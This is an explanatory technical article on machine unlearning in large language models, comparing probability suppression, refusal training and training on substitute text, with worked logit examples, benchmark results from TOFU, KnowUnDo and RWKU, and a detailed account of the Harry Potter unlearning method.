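# Unlearning by training on substitute text: replacing what a language model knows while keeping it fluent

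## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove part of what a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the unwanted part is usually someone's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or information that would help a person build a weapon. The motivation is partly legal, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to erasure of personal data.

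A developer can lower the probability that the model produces the unwanted text, or train the model to produce something else in its place. Researchers increasingly train models on substitutes. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that one reason is that lowering probabilities doesn't constrain what the model outputs instead.

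### Some vocabulary

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the scores into probabilities. A token with logit zᵢ therefore has probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The probabilities add up to one, so lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of others, even if no one has chosen which.

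Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine its predictions. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set. Training normally minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The loss is small when those probabilities are high. When the target is a whole distribution over next tokens rather than a single correct one, developers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q agree and grows as they become more different. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them.

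Three more terms are specific to unlearning. The forget set is the text or question-answer pairs whose content the model should no longer know. The retain set is text whose content the model should still know; researchers use it in training, testing or both. The retrained model is what training from scratch on everything except the forget set would produce, and it is the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate.

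Retraining a model without the data to be removed is usually too expensive, because a single deletion request would mean repeating the whole training run. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU* that a fact about a person may come from many passages scattered across the pretraining corpus, and someone would have to find them all before leaving them out. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained model is therefore mostly a theoretical reference, and researchers can seldom measure unlearned models against it.

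### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Papers on unlearning describe success in at least three ways. The first is that the model's outputs on any prompt look like those of a model retrained without the forget set. The second is that the model never states the fact to be removed, whatever the prompt. The third, and most demanding, is that the weights hold no trace of the fact, so nobody could recover it by inspecting the model's internals or by training it a little further.

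*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user asking how fans can contact Priya Gupta. A model that has learned her private email address outputs priya.gupta@delhimail.in. A model damaged by crude unlearning might output "at at." A model trained on vague replies answers that fans can use conventional electronic communication channels. Neither of the last two outputs contains the address, at least on this prompt, but only the vague reply is a coherent sentence.

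The retrained model's training data contains many addresses but not this one, so the model might well make one up. Its guess could be partly or wholly right, since the address follows the most common pattern of first name, dot, surname. A model could therefore behave exactly like the retrained model and still occasionally state the fact. Conversely, a model that declines to give Gupta's address but invents one for any other obscure author never states the fact, but it differs from any retrained model, which would not single her out. An attentive user could infer that there was something to hide.

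The vague reply also doesn't establish whether traces of the address remain in the model. The model may have lost the address, or it may only have learned to respond differently to this kind of question. Another prompt, perhaps the first half of the address, might elicit the rest. If no prompt works, further training might still recover it.

Which aim matters depends on who wants the knowledge removed. Gupta probably cares most that the model never states her address, even in response to hostile prompts. A company that publishes its model's weights needs more than that, because anyone can download the weights and train them further.

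The literature doesn't distinguish these aims very carefully. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, reports that its model answers questions about the forget set as if it had never seen that data, and equates this with "complete removal." This infers what the model contains from its behavior on one set of questions. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) count a removal as successful whenever the model's most probable answer differs from the old one. By that measure, a model that answers "at at" succeeds, and so does one in which the true address is still a close second. Qiu and colleagues treat the retrained model as unavailable and restate the goal as no longer memorizing the forget set. Under the most common definition, a model has memorized a text if some prompt can extract it, so their goal is close to a strict version of never stating the fact.

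### Three families of method

Suppression minimizes log p(x) for each text x in the forget set. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and raises the cross-entropy loss on that text. Nothing stops the descent, because log p has no lower limit. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. For a question x and its old answer y it minimizes

−(2/β) · log σ( −β · log[ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ] ),

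where p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. Once p has fallen well below p₀ the expression flattens out and the push fades. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, cite a theoretical result that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero, and that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. Developers often add a term to protect the retain set, either the ordinary loss on it or a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions there. Neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies what the model should output instead of the old text, and fluency tends to suffer.

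Refusal training teaches the model to answer a question q about the forget set with a stock reply r, by minimizing −log p(r|q). *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which r was one of a hundred phrasings of "I don't know" and the objective also included the ordinary loss on the retain set. The known weakness of refusal training is over-refusal, where the model starts to decline questions unrelated to the forget set.

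Substitution minimizes −log p(ã|q), where ã is a replacement answer, or −log p(x̃), where x̃ is a whole replacement passage. Ye and colleagues write the objective this way for false answers. Xu and colleagues use the same loss for vague answers and add general question-answering data, the ordinary loss on the retain set, and a KL term that keeps the model close to its original predictions on that set. The substitute can also be a teacher distribution, a full set of next-token probabilities at each position, in which case the developer minimizes the divergence from it. Substitution is close to model editing, a neighboring field whose methods change one stored fact into another. Qiu and colleagues distinguish editing from unlearning because editing has a predefined target, while unlearning need not replace what it removes. Substitution also has a predefined target, so this distinction barely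 separates it from editing.

A refusal is formally a substitute, since the two objectives are identical once r replaces ã. Ye and colleagues group refusals and false answers together as ways of training an alternative answer, but then treat the two as separate paradigms. Qiu and colleagues' category of "substitute responses," meaning appropriate replies that don't disclose the knowledge, could easily include a polite refusal.

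The better reason for keeping refusal training separate from training on substitute text is that they teach the model different things. The same refusal fits thousands of questions, so training on it can succeed by teaching the model when to decline, without replacing the old fact. Results from Jin and colleagues fit this explanation, because the effect of their training depended largely on the question format. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 (8B), an open model from Meta, to refuse questions about a famous person. Word overlap with the correct answers fell from 76.4% to 13.4% on direct questions, but only from 85.9% to 72.7% when the model had to fill in a blank in a sentence about the same person. On direct questions about neighboring subjects, which the model should have kept answering, overlap fell from 85.3% to 45.6%.

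### The test sets

TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all, written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full collection and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the knowledge has only one source, they can make a stand-in for the retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy on the remaining authors alone. This is a major advantage of TOFU, and its main measure, forget quality, depends on the stand-in. For each question about a removed author, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, adjusting all probabilities for length. They calculate this ratio for the unlearned model and for the stand-in, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A high p-value means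 that the test did not detect a difference between the models.

So TOFU can test whether an unlearned model behaves like the retrained one, but only through one rather narrow statistic. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that outputs gibberish can pass, because it may give equally tiny probabilities to true and false answers. They therefore pair forget quality with a measure of model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 out of 1 for word overlap with the answers about the fictitious authors, presumably because answers repeat the wording of questions and some details are easy to guess. After fine-tuning it scored 0.98. Since a model never trained on these authors would still score above zero, an unlearned model that scores zero has overshot.

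The privacy half of KnowUnDo, from Tian and colleagues, can show whether a method distinguishes between facts about the same person. TOFU cannot show this because it removes entire authors. KnowUnDo also uses invented authors, but the model should forget each author's email, address and parents while keeping the name, genre, birth details and awards. There are 510 items to forget and 549 to keep. However, the private facts are simulated and enter the model through fine-tuning, and the success measure only checks that the old answer no longer ranks first. The benchmark's other half covers 30 books and separates requests to rewrite or extend them from requests for reviews and recommendations.

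RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, targets 200 real and very famous people, so the knowledge is already in the model from pretraining. Its probes for the forgotten knowledge consist of 3,268 sentences with blanks, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts such as role play, hints and questions in other languages, for a total of 13,131. Another 11,379 probes cover neighboring knowledge. After unlearning the novelist Stephen King, for instance, a model should not be able to name the author of *The Shining* but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues supply no text to unlearn from. In their main experiments, they train the model on descriptions of the target that it wrote itself.

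RWKU is the best of the three for checking whether a model ever outputs the fact, because of the breadth of its probes. It can't show whether the model behaves like the retrained model, because no retrained model exists for comparison. Its targets are also odd. Maini and colleagues ask what it would even mean to forget a former president, and expect real requests to come from people who appear in only a few documents. Comparisons on RWKU also need care, because the scores depend heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. With NPO on Llama 3, training all the weights lowered the overall forget score from 79.6 to 26.2 and the neighbor score from 90.7 to 72.6. With LoRA, the scores fell only to 69.7 and 86.7.

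In both TOFU and the privacy half of KnowUnDo, the model learns the facts through brief fine-tuning just before the test, a limitation that Maini and colleagues describe as "by design". Such facts may be easier to remove because they are relatively isolated, whereas knowledge from pretraining has had a long time to become entangled with everything else the model knows. A method that runs fine-tuning in reverse can also more or less undo the training that added them.

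The most direct evidence that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove than pretrained knowledge comes from Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. Using two models that take both images and text, they compared pretrained knowledge of real faces and landmarks with fine-tuned knowledge of matching invented ones, and applied NPO with identical settings. In both models, the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly. They also argue theoretically that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned knowledge without damaging anything older. Removing pretrained knowledge, under the assumptions of their proof, must damage other knowledge, and the guaranteed damage grows roughly with the square of the amount of forgetting required. The argument is less helpful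 for TOFU, because the model learned the authors it is meant to retain in the same fine-tuning, so restoring the old weights would delete them too.

Chew and colleagues' direct comparison used suppression, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that substitution follows the same pattern. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) offers a hint in the same direction for text-only models. Basic unlearning methods seemed to do better on fine-tuned knowledge, while editing methods, which write in a new answer, seemed to do better on pretrained knowledge. However, the two kinds of knowledge came from different datasets in that study, which may explain some of the difference.

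## Why lowering the probability of a text damages fluency

The case for substitution began with objections to gradient ascent, which means running training backwards on a text. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B, another open model from Meta. They write that gradient ascent on the books, an obvious approach, didn't give promising results, though they report no figures. They explain why using two unfinished sentences as examples.

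In one example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and introduces himself, and the text breaks off after "My name is". If the next word in the book is "Harry", gradient ascent penalizes the model for predicting it. But "Harry" is predictable without any knowledge of the novels, because the sentence has just named the speaker. The penalty would therefore mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is".

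The other sentence, *Harry Potter's two best friends are ___*, does depend on the novels. The original model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Pushing "Ron" out of first place would take a great many training steps, and "Hermione" would then replace it.

Most tokens in any text reflect general language rather than the content a developer wants to remove, and lowering the text's probability penalizes them along with the rest. This method also doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the probability it removes goes to tokens that nobody chose. Those tokens may reveal as much as the original ones did, or they may not form a sentence.

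### What a training step does to the logits

The claim about where the probability goes follows from a short calculation. Let t be the token that the developer wants to suppress. Gradient ascent minimizes log pₜ, which equals zₜ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The derivative of this with respect to the logit zⱼ is 1 − pⱼ if j is the target, and −pⱼ if it is any other token. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so with step size η the changes are

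Δzⱼ = η(pⱼ − 1) if j = t, and Δzⱼ = ηpⱼ otherwise.

When a developer trains towards a substitute distribution q instead, the loss is −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ. Its derivative is pⱼ − qⱼ, a standard result that *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses, and the change is

Δzⱼ = η(qⱼ − pⱼ).

Gradient ascent lowers the target token's logit and raises all the other logits by a total equal to that drop. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains most.

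Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Harry went to find ___" and gives "Ron" a probability of 0.60, "Hermione" 0.35 and "her" 0.05. (The numbers are invented, but Eldan and Russinovich did use "her" as the replacement for "Ron" in one passage of their training data.) With η = 1, one step of gradient ascent on "Ron" changes the three logits by −0.40, +0.35 and +0.05. One step of training towards "her" changes them by −0.60, −0.35 and +0.95. Converting the logits back into probabilities and repeating the step gives the following.

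| | Ron | Hermione | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Suppressing "Ron", 1 step | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Suppressing "Ron", 2 steps | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Suppressing "Ron", 3 steps | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Training towards "her", 1 step | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Training towards "her", 2 steps | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Training towards "her", 3 steps | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

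Suppression removes "Ron" faster, but it leaves the model almost certain of "Hermione", which only someone who knows the novels would expect. It also makes the harmless word "her" less likely than it was at the start. Training towards "her" lowers the logits of both names. The probability of "Hermione" hardly changes on the first step, because "Ron" is falling faster, but then it drops too. With very small steps, it would rise slightly before falling.

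*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the simpler assumption that suppression leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged, so "Hermione" would stay seven times as likely as "her". The exact update is worse, since it raises the ratio above nine after one step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Gradient ascent takes probability from unlikely tokens as well as from its target, and concentrates it on the token that is already most likely. The effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely, so suppression does the most harm when it continues after the model has stopped predicting the target.

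This calculation makes an important simplification by including only the direct effect on one prediction. Training changes the weights rather than the logits themselves, and the same weights produce the predictions for every other text, so training also has side effects on those predictions.

### A loss with no floor

The target's logit moves by η(pₜ − 1), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the token and approaches −η as its probability pₜ approaches zero. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different loss, points out that this is backwards, because the updates grow as there is less left to remove. The loss also has no lower bound, so training never converges.

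This also qualifies the claim that suppression penalizes general language. A token like "is" after "My name" might have a probability of 0.99, so gradient ascent initially lowers its logit by only 0.01η. The damage to very predictable words should therefore start slowly and speed up as they become less predictable. Published results seem to fit this. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), plain gradient ascent made the loss on the retain set explode within tens of steps, model utility fell to 0.000, and the output turned into noise. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that when gradient ascent was run on two of TOFU's invented authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Stopping early would help, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

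When training towards a substitute, by contrast, the loss −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ can't go below the entropy of q. It reaches that minimum when p equals q, and the step η(qⱼ − pⱼ) shrinks to zero as p approaches q. If the substitute is a single token, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, but the steps still shrink.

The training target must stay fixed. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) builds its target from the model's own predictions, with a penalty on the unwanted token. When the target changed with the model during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The remedy was to compute the target from the original model and leave it unchanged.

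### The probability seesaw

Xu and colleagues call the effect of suppression on the remaining tokens a "probability seesaw". They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, the benchmark of private facts about invented authors. In Llama 2, which spread its probability over several candidates, they describe two stages. First the second most likely token becomes the most likely, and it may be just as sensitive as the token it replaces. Then suppression lowers the probability of the new top tokens as well, and the probability scatters over random tokens. In Gemma, a Google model that had put nearly all its probability on one token, the probability scattered without the intermediate stage. The unlearning methods were versions of gradient ascent and NPO that already included the ordinary loss on the retain set.

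The calculation above explains the first stage but not the second. If a developer only suppresses "Ron", the probability of "Hermione" keeps rising. Something else must lower it, perhaps other passages in the forget set where "Hermione" is the target, or the side effects of changing shared weights.

Other experiments also suggest that during unlearning, a model first produces related text and later produces nonsense. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked the probability of whole answers rather than single tokens. Both gradient ascent and NPO first made likely paraphrases of the old answer more probable. Gradient ascent later made those paraphrases improbable too.

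Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B, a small open model, from producing harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful texts had risen above 60. If that is the usual average over tokens, the typical token in those texts now had a probability of around one in 10²⁶. Yet the model still gave harmful answers to harmful questions, in different words. After about 1,000 batches, it answered the same questions with only whitespace. By then its answers to ordinary questions had also got worse. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it just repeated a heading.

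### Slowing suppression down

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to deal with the missing floor. Its gradient is the gradient of log p(y|x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

where p and p₀ are the probabilities of the whole answer under the current and the original model. At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. As p falls, W shrinks towards zero.

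When β is small, the brake takes effect late. At β = 0.1, W is still 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely. It falls to 0.02 when the answer is 10²⁰ times less likely. A 20-token answer reaches that point once each of its tokens has become ten times less likely.

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO collapses exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent in a simplified model, logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples. Gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The weights still diverge under NPO, and the researchers suggest that some divergence may be unavoidable when the goal is to reverse training. They also tested methods for making Llama-2-7B forget 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. Of the methods they tried, only NPO combined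 with a retain loss passed the forget-quality test while preserving most of the model's utility.

However, W multiplies every logit change for a given answer by the same number. This changes how far the logits move but not their direction, so "Hermione" still gains most when NPO suppresses "Ron". This agrees with the measurements in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, where NPO left the probability on paraphrases, and its outputs stayed much closer in meaning to the old answers than the retrained model's did. NPO therefore prevents the collapse into noise partly by stopping while the model still outputs nearly the same answer in other words.

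### Penalties that protect the retain set

A penalty on the retain set addresses the damage to general language more directly. The retain set contains many phrases like "my name is", so ordinary training on it raises their probabilities, counteracting the suppression that lowers them.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 and were surprised that forget quality improved along with utility up to a weight of about 2. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the template of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model produces a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it. If so, the retain set works as a rough, indirect form of substitute text, because training on it teaches the model what kind of sentence to answer with.

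Results like this depend heavily on details such as the choice of retain loss. Xu and colleagues also combined NPO with the ordinary retain loss, and on KnowUnDo the model's answers about the removed facts scored 1.1 out of 5 for fluency. Replacing that loss with a KL penalty raised the score to 4.7, but the model also forgot less.

### Repairs that borrow from substitution

Some recent repairs also specify what should become more likely. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each text in the forget set with several harmless "normal" texts. For TOFU, these are the most similar items in the retain set, or "I don't know" where nothing is similar enough. For the Harry Potter novels, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes them. A smoothing rate r controls the mix of forget and normal texts. At r = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent, and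 at negative values it lowers the probability of the forget text while raising that of the normal texts.

The negative values did best, but the improvement was uneven. With two authors to remove, forget quality on OPT-2.7B rose from 0.054 to 0.405, while utility fell slightly. Pang and colleagues claim the best forget quality on all three models they tested, but on Llama-2-7B their best result only tied plain gradient ascent. Both scored 0.0068, far below the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues treat as meaningful forgetting.

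*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) works on individual tokens. Its loss lowers the target's logit and raises those of a selected set of competitors, and it switches off once the target is far enough below them. This prevents training from lowering the target's probability without limit. Whether it also solves the "Hermione" problem depends on which competitors are selected, because those that are already more likely are raised more.

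In both cases the developer now chooses where at least some of the probability goes, so I think they support the argument for substitution rather than refute it.

### Choosing which tokens to suppress

The most direct fix for the "my name is" example is to leave those words alone. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) give each token in the forget set a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to suppress it. They count a token as general language if the model can't suppress it without getting worse on the retain set. A small scoring function estimates this from the model's internal activations. It starts by giving every token a weight of one half, and training then alternates between improving the scores and updating the model. Their loss also can't fall without limit, because they multiply log p by a power of p.

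Their experiments help separate the effect of penalizing general-language tokens from the effect of using a loss with no floor. They measure unlearning quality as the percentage of knowledge removed from the forget set minus the percentage lost from the retain set. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with 20 TOFU authors to remove, gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 24.8. Adding perfect labels for which tokens mattered raised this to 39.5. Using a loss with a floor, but no labels, gave 41.5. Doing both gave 86.2, or 78.1 with learned weights in place of the perfect labels. These are single runs on a small model, but the gaps are large. Penalizing general language seems to be a problem, but fixing it doesn't help very much while the loss has no floor.

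The same paper is also the best evidence that suppression needn't ruin a model. Yüce and colleagues tuned every method over dozens of trials, and argue that earlier papers often made strong baselines look weak by tuning them too little. The 1B model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 45.1% to 45.0% after tuned NPO removed ten authors from it.

That figure is weaker evidence about fluency than it looks, because a model can pick the right option out of four without being able to write a sentence. In the same tests on the 1B model, a method called JensUn left MMLU unchanged at 45.1% after removing 20 authors, but the model's score for varied wording fell from 559 to 343. Xu and colleagues saw MMLU drop by only about one point in models whose answers human raters rated near the bottom for fluency.

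The other measurements for tuned NPO are more convincing. Its score for varied wording was 565, slightly better than the original model's 559, and a language model acting as judge preferred its replies to general instructions about as often as the original's. But it removed only about half of the targeted knowledge. Tuning seems to have selected settings that stop unlearning before the text degrades, which leaves the forgetting incomplete.

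With learned token weights, this trade-off nearly disappears on TOFU. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they removed 95% of the targeted knowledge and lost 3.5% of the retained knowledge, with no loss of variety in the wording. Results are worse for knowledge from pretraining. When Yüce and colleagues removed ten famous people from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, NPO removed 48% of the targeted knowledge and lost 39% of the retained knowledge, and the judge clearly preferred the original model's replies. Learned weights removed 81% and lost 23%.

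So suppression doesn't have to damage general fluency, at least for facts that the model learned in a brief fine-tuning. Most tokens do reflect general language, but a developer can mostly avoid penalizing them, and only the cruder losses have no lower bound. The premise that holds up best is that suppression never specifies what the model should say instead. Token weights don't change this, since they only determine which words to suppress. Yüce and colleagues measured fluency on general instructions, so a model that produced gibberish whenever someone asked about a removed author could still have scored well.

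How much the loss of fluency matters depends on the developer's goal. Yao and colleagues argue that nonsense is acceptable when a developer with few resources mainly needs harmful replies to stop. They also prefer no answer to a wrong one, and criticize Eldan and Russinovich's approach because it can lead a model to describe Harry Potter as an actor, writer or director. Their position is reasonable if the only goal is that the model never states the old content, but not if the model should behave like one retrained without that content, which would answer questions about it in ordinary English. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model that behaved this way, so they had to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict at each word.

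## Predicting what a model that never read the text would say

Eldan and Russinovich call this estimate the generic prediction, meaning the next token a model would choose if it had never trained on the text to be removed. No such model existed for the Harry Potter novels, so they estimated its predictions using Llama-2-7B, which had learned their content well. They combined two techniques, comparing the model with a copy trained further on the books and recording how the model continued the text after they changed the names in it.

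### A copy that knows the books too well

It is easier to train a model to know more about a book than to know less. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three more passes over the novels (2.1 million tokens) and about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The result, which they call the reinforced model, mentions the books with hardly any prompting. Given only "His best friends were", it continues with Ron and Hermione.

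The extra training raises the logits of tokens that depend on the books, so comparing the two models should reveal which tokens those are. The formula is

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each v is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The baseline is the original model, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the extra training raised a token's logit, the formula subtracts α times the increase from the baseline logit. Otherwise, it leaves the baseline logit unchanged.

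Eldan and Russinovich first wrote the formula without ReLU. They added it to use information only from the logits that had risen in the reinforced model, and they report that it seemed to work better. With ReLU, however, adding the same number to all of a model's logits can change the generic prediction by changing which of the differences are positive, even though it doesn't change that model's probabilities.

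The technique helps with prompts that hint at the books without naming anyone. After training on these predictions, the model was much less likely to complete "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was" with "Harry Potter". It fails in two other situations.

In one case, the two models rank the same names differently. Suppose Harry has just left the headmaster's office and the text breaks off at "On his way to find". The baseline might rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which reproduces the plot more accurately, ranks "Hermione" first. The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" and may leave the score for "Ron" unchanged, which makes "Ron" more probable than before.

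In the other case, the prompt already contains a famous name, and the baseline is nearly certain of the book's continuation. Further training then makes almost no difference, as the calculation in the previous section predicts. Ordinary training raises the target's logit by η(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to one. Since the two models barely differ, the formula subtracts almost nothing.

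### Changing the names

The other technique replaces famous names directly. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list the expressions peculiar to them ("anchor terms"), with a generic alternative for each (a "generic translation"). "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Felix Felicis" became "Fortune Elixir". The combined dictionary had about 1,500 entries.

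The method then replaces the anchor terms throughout the text and has the original model predict each next token. Given "Harry Potter studies", the model predicts "magic". Given the same text about somebody called Jon, it should predict something like "art" or "at the local elementary school". The model should learn to make these generic predictions about Harry.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the link between Harry Potter and magic, rather than the name itself, so they kept the original names in the input during the final training and taught the model to continue them in a generic way. They rejected the much simpler method of swapping the model's internal representations of "Harry" and "Jon" so that it treats "Harry" as "Jon", because anyone could undo this by writing "Jon" in the prompt and translating the answer back.

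### How the two techniques fit together

Algorithm 1 in the paper builds the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. For each block it does the following:

1. It replaces the anchor terms to make a translated copy. A translation can have more or fewer tokens than the original, so the algorithm also records which positions correspond.
2. The baseline model reads the translated copy and produces logits at every position.
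3. The reinforced model reads the original block and produces its own logits.
4. The algorithm applies the formula to these two sets of logits and stores the result alongside the original block.

Step 2 changes the meaning of the formula. When Eldan and Russinovich first introduce it, both models read the same text. In Algorithm 1, the baseline reads about Jon while the reinforced model reads about Harry:

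v_generic = v_baseline(translated) − α · ReLU(v_reinforced(original) − v_baseline(translated)).

The difference now reflects both the extra training and the famous names in the text, so it is large for any token associated with those names.

An example with invented logits shows the effect. Suppose the text is "Harry went back to his potions lesson, where he saw ___", and each word is a single token. The translated copy replaces "Harry" with "Jon" but keeps the potions lesson, which still suggests Snape, the potions teacher in the novels. Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5.

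| | Ron | Hermione | Snape | his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, original text | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforced model, original text | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Formula with both reading the original | 9.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Baseline, translated text | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Algorithm 1 | −32.0 | −38.5 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

If both models read the original text, "Ron" and "Hermione" swap ranks and the formula picks "Ron", whose probability among these four words rises from 0.56 to 0.94. If the developer uses only the translated text, "Ron" and "Hermione" are no longer a problem, but "Snape" ranks first.

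Algorithm 1 picks "his". For "Hermione", the difference between the models is 9.5 − 1.5 = 8.0, so the formula subtracts five times that, or 40. For "Snape", the difference is only 0.8, but subtracting 4 is enough to put the word below "his". The logit of "his" is lower in the reinforced model, so the formula subtracts nothing and it stays at 6.5. The model then trains on the original sentence, with "his" as the correct next word.

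*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as training a model to imitate a teacher distribution. Eldan and Russinovich's original version is cruder because it keeps only the token with the highest logit. A model that had never read the books would presumably spread its probability over many names when predicting who Harry's friend is, and a single label discards that spread.

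The labels are the model's own predictions, so they don't have to come from the dictionary. In a sample of the training data, one "Harry" has the label "Jack", although the dictionary pairs Harry with Jon. In "They directed their wands", the label for "wands" is "gaze".

### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Translating the names can also make the model write inconsistent text. In the translated copy of *Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is Harry"*, the speaker is Jon, so the baseline predicts that he will introduce himself as Jon. The training text still uses "Harry" in the first half of the sentence, so the model would learn that people called Harry introduce themselves as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that it did start to write inconsistent text of this kind.

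They changed the loss to count an anchor term only the first time it appears in a block, so the second "Harry" in the example doesn't affect training. They also lowered the logits of translations whose anchor terms had already appeared. This makes "Jon" less likely to become the label at other positions in the block, where the book has a different word.

These changes work around the problem, but main characters' names come up constantly in a novel, and the model now learns nothing from most of the places where they occur. Liu and colleagues later addressed the cause of the problem by moving the probability that the model gives to the substitute name back to the original name.

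### What happened to Llama 2

The final training took around 150 steps, or about an hour on a single GPU. Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books from its completions and its next-token probabilities. They also ran seven standard benchmarks, three of which are in the table. ARC-Challenge consists of hard school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to.

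| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

Most of the change in familiarity came in the first 20 steps. After step 80, the completion score didn't improve, while the benchmark scores kept falling by a few thousandths. None of the seven benchmark scores fell by more than 0.026 in total. The benchmarks are all question-answering tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the model writes.

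The sample completions are fluent. The original model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the Gryffindor common room, while the new model continued it with a trip to the park to play basketball. The new model also described Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

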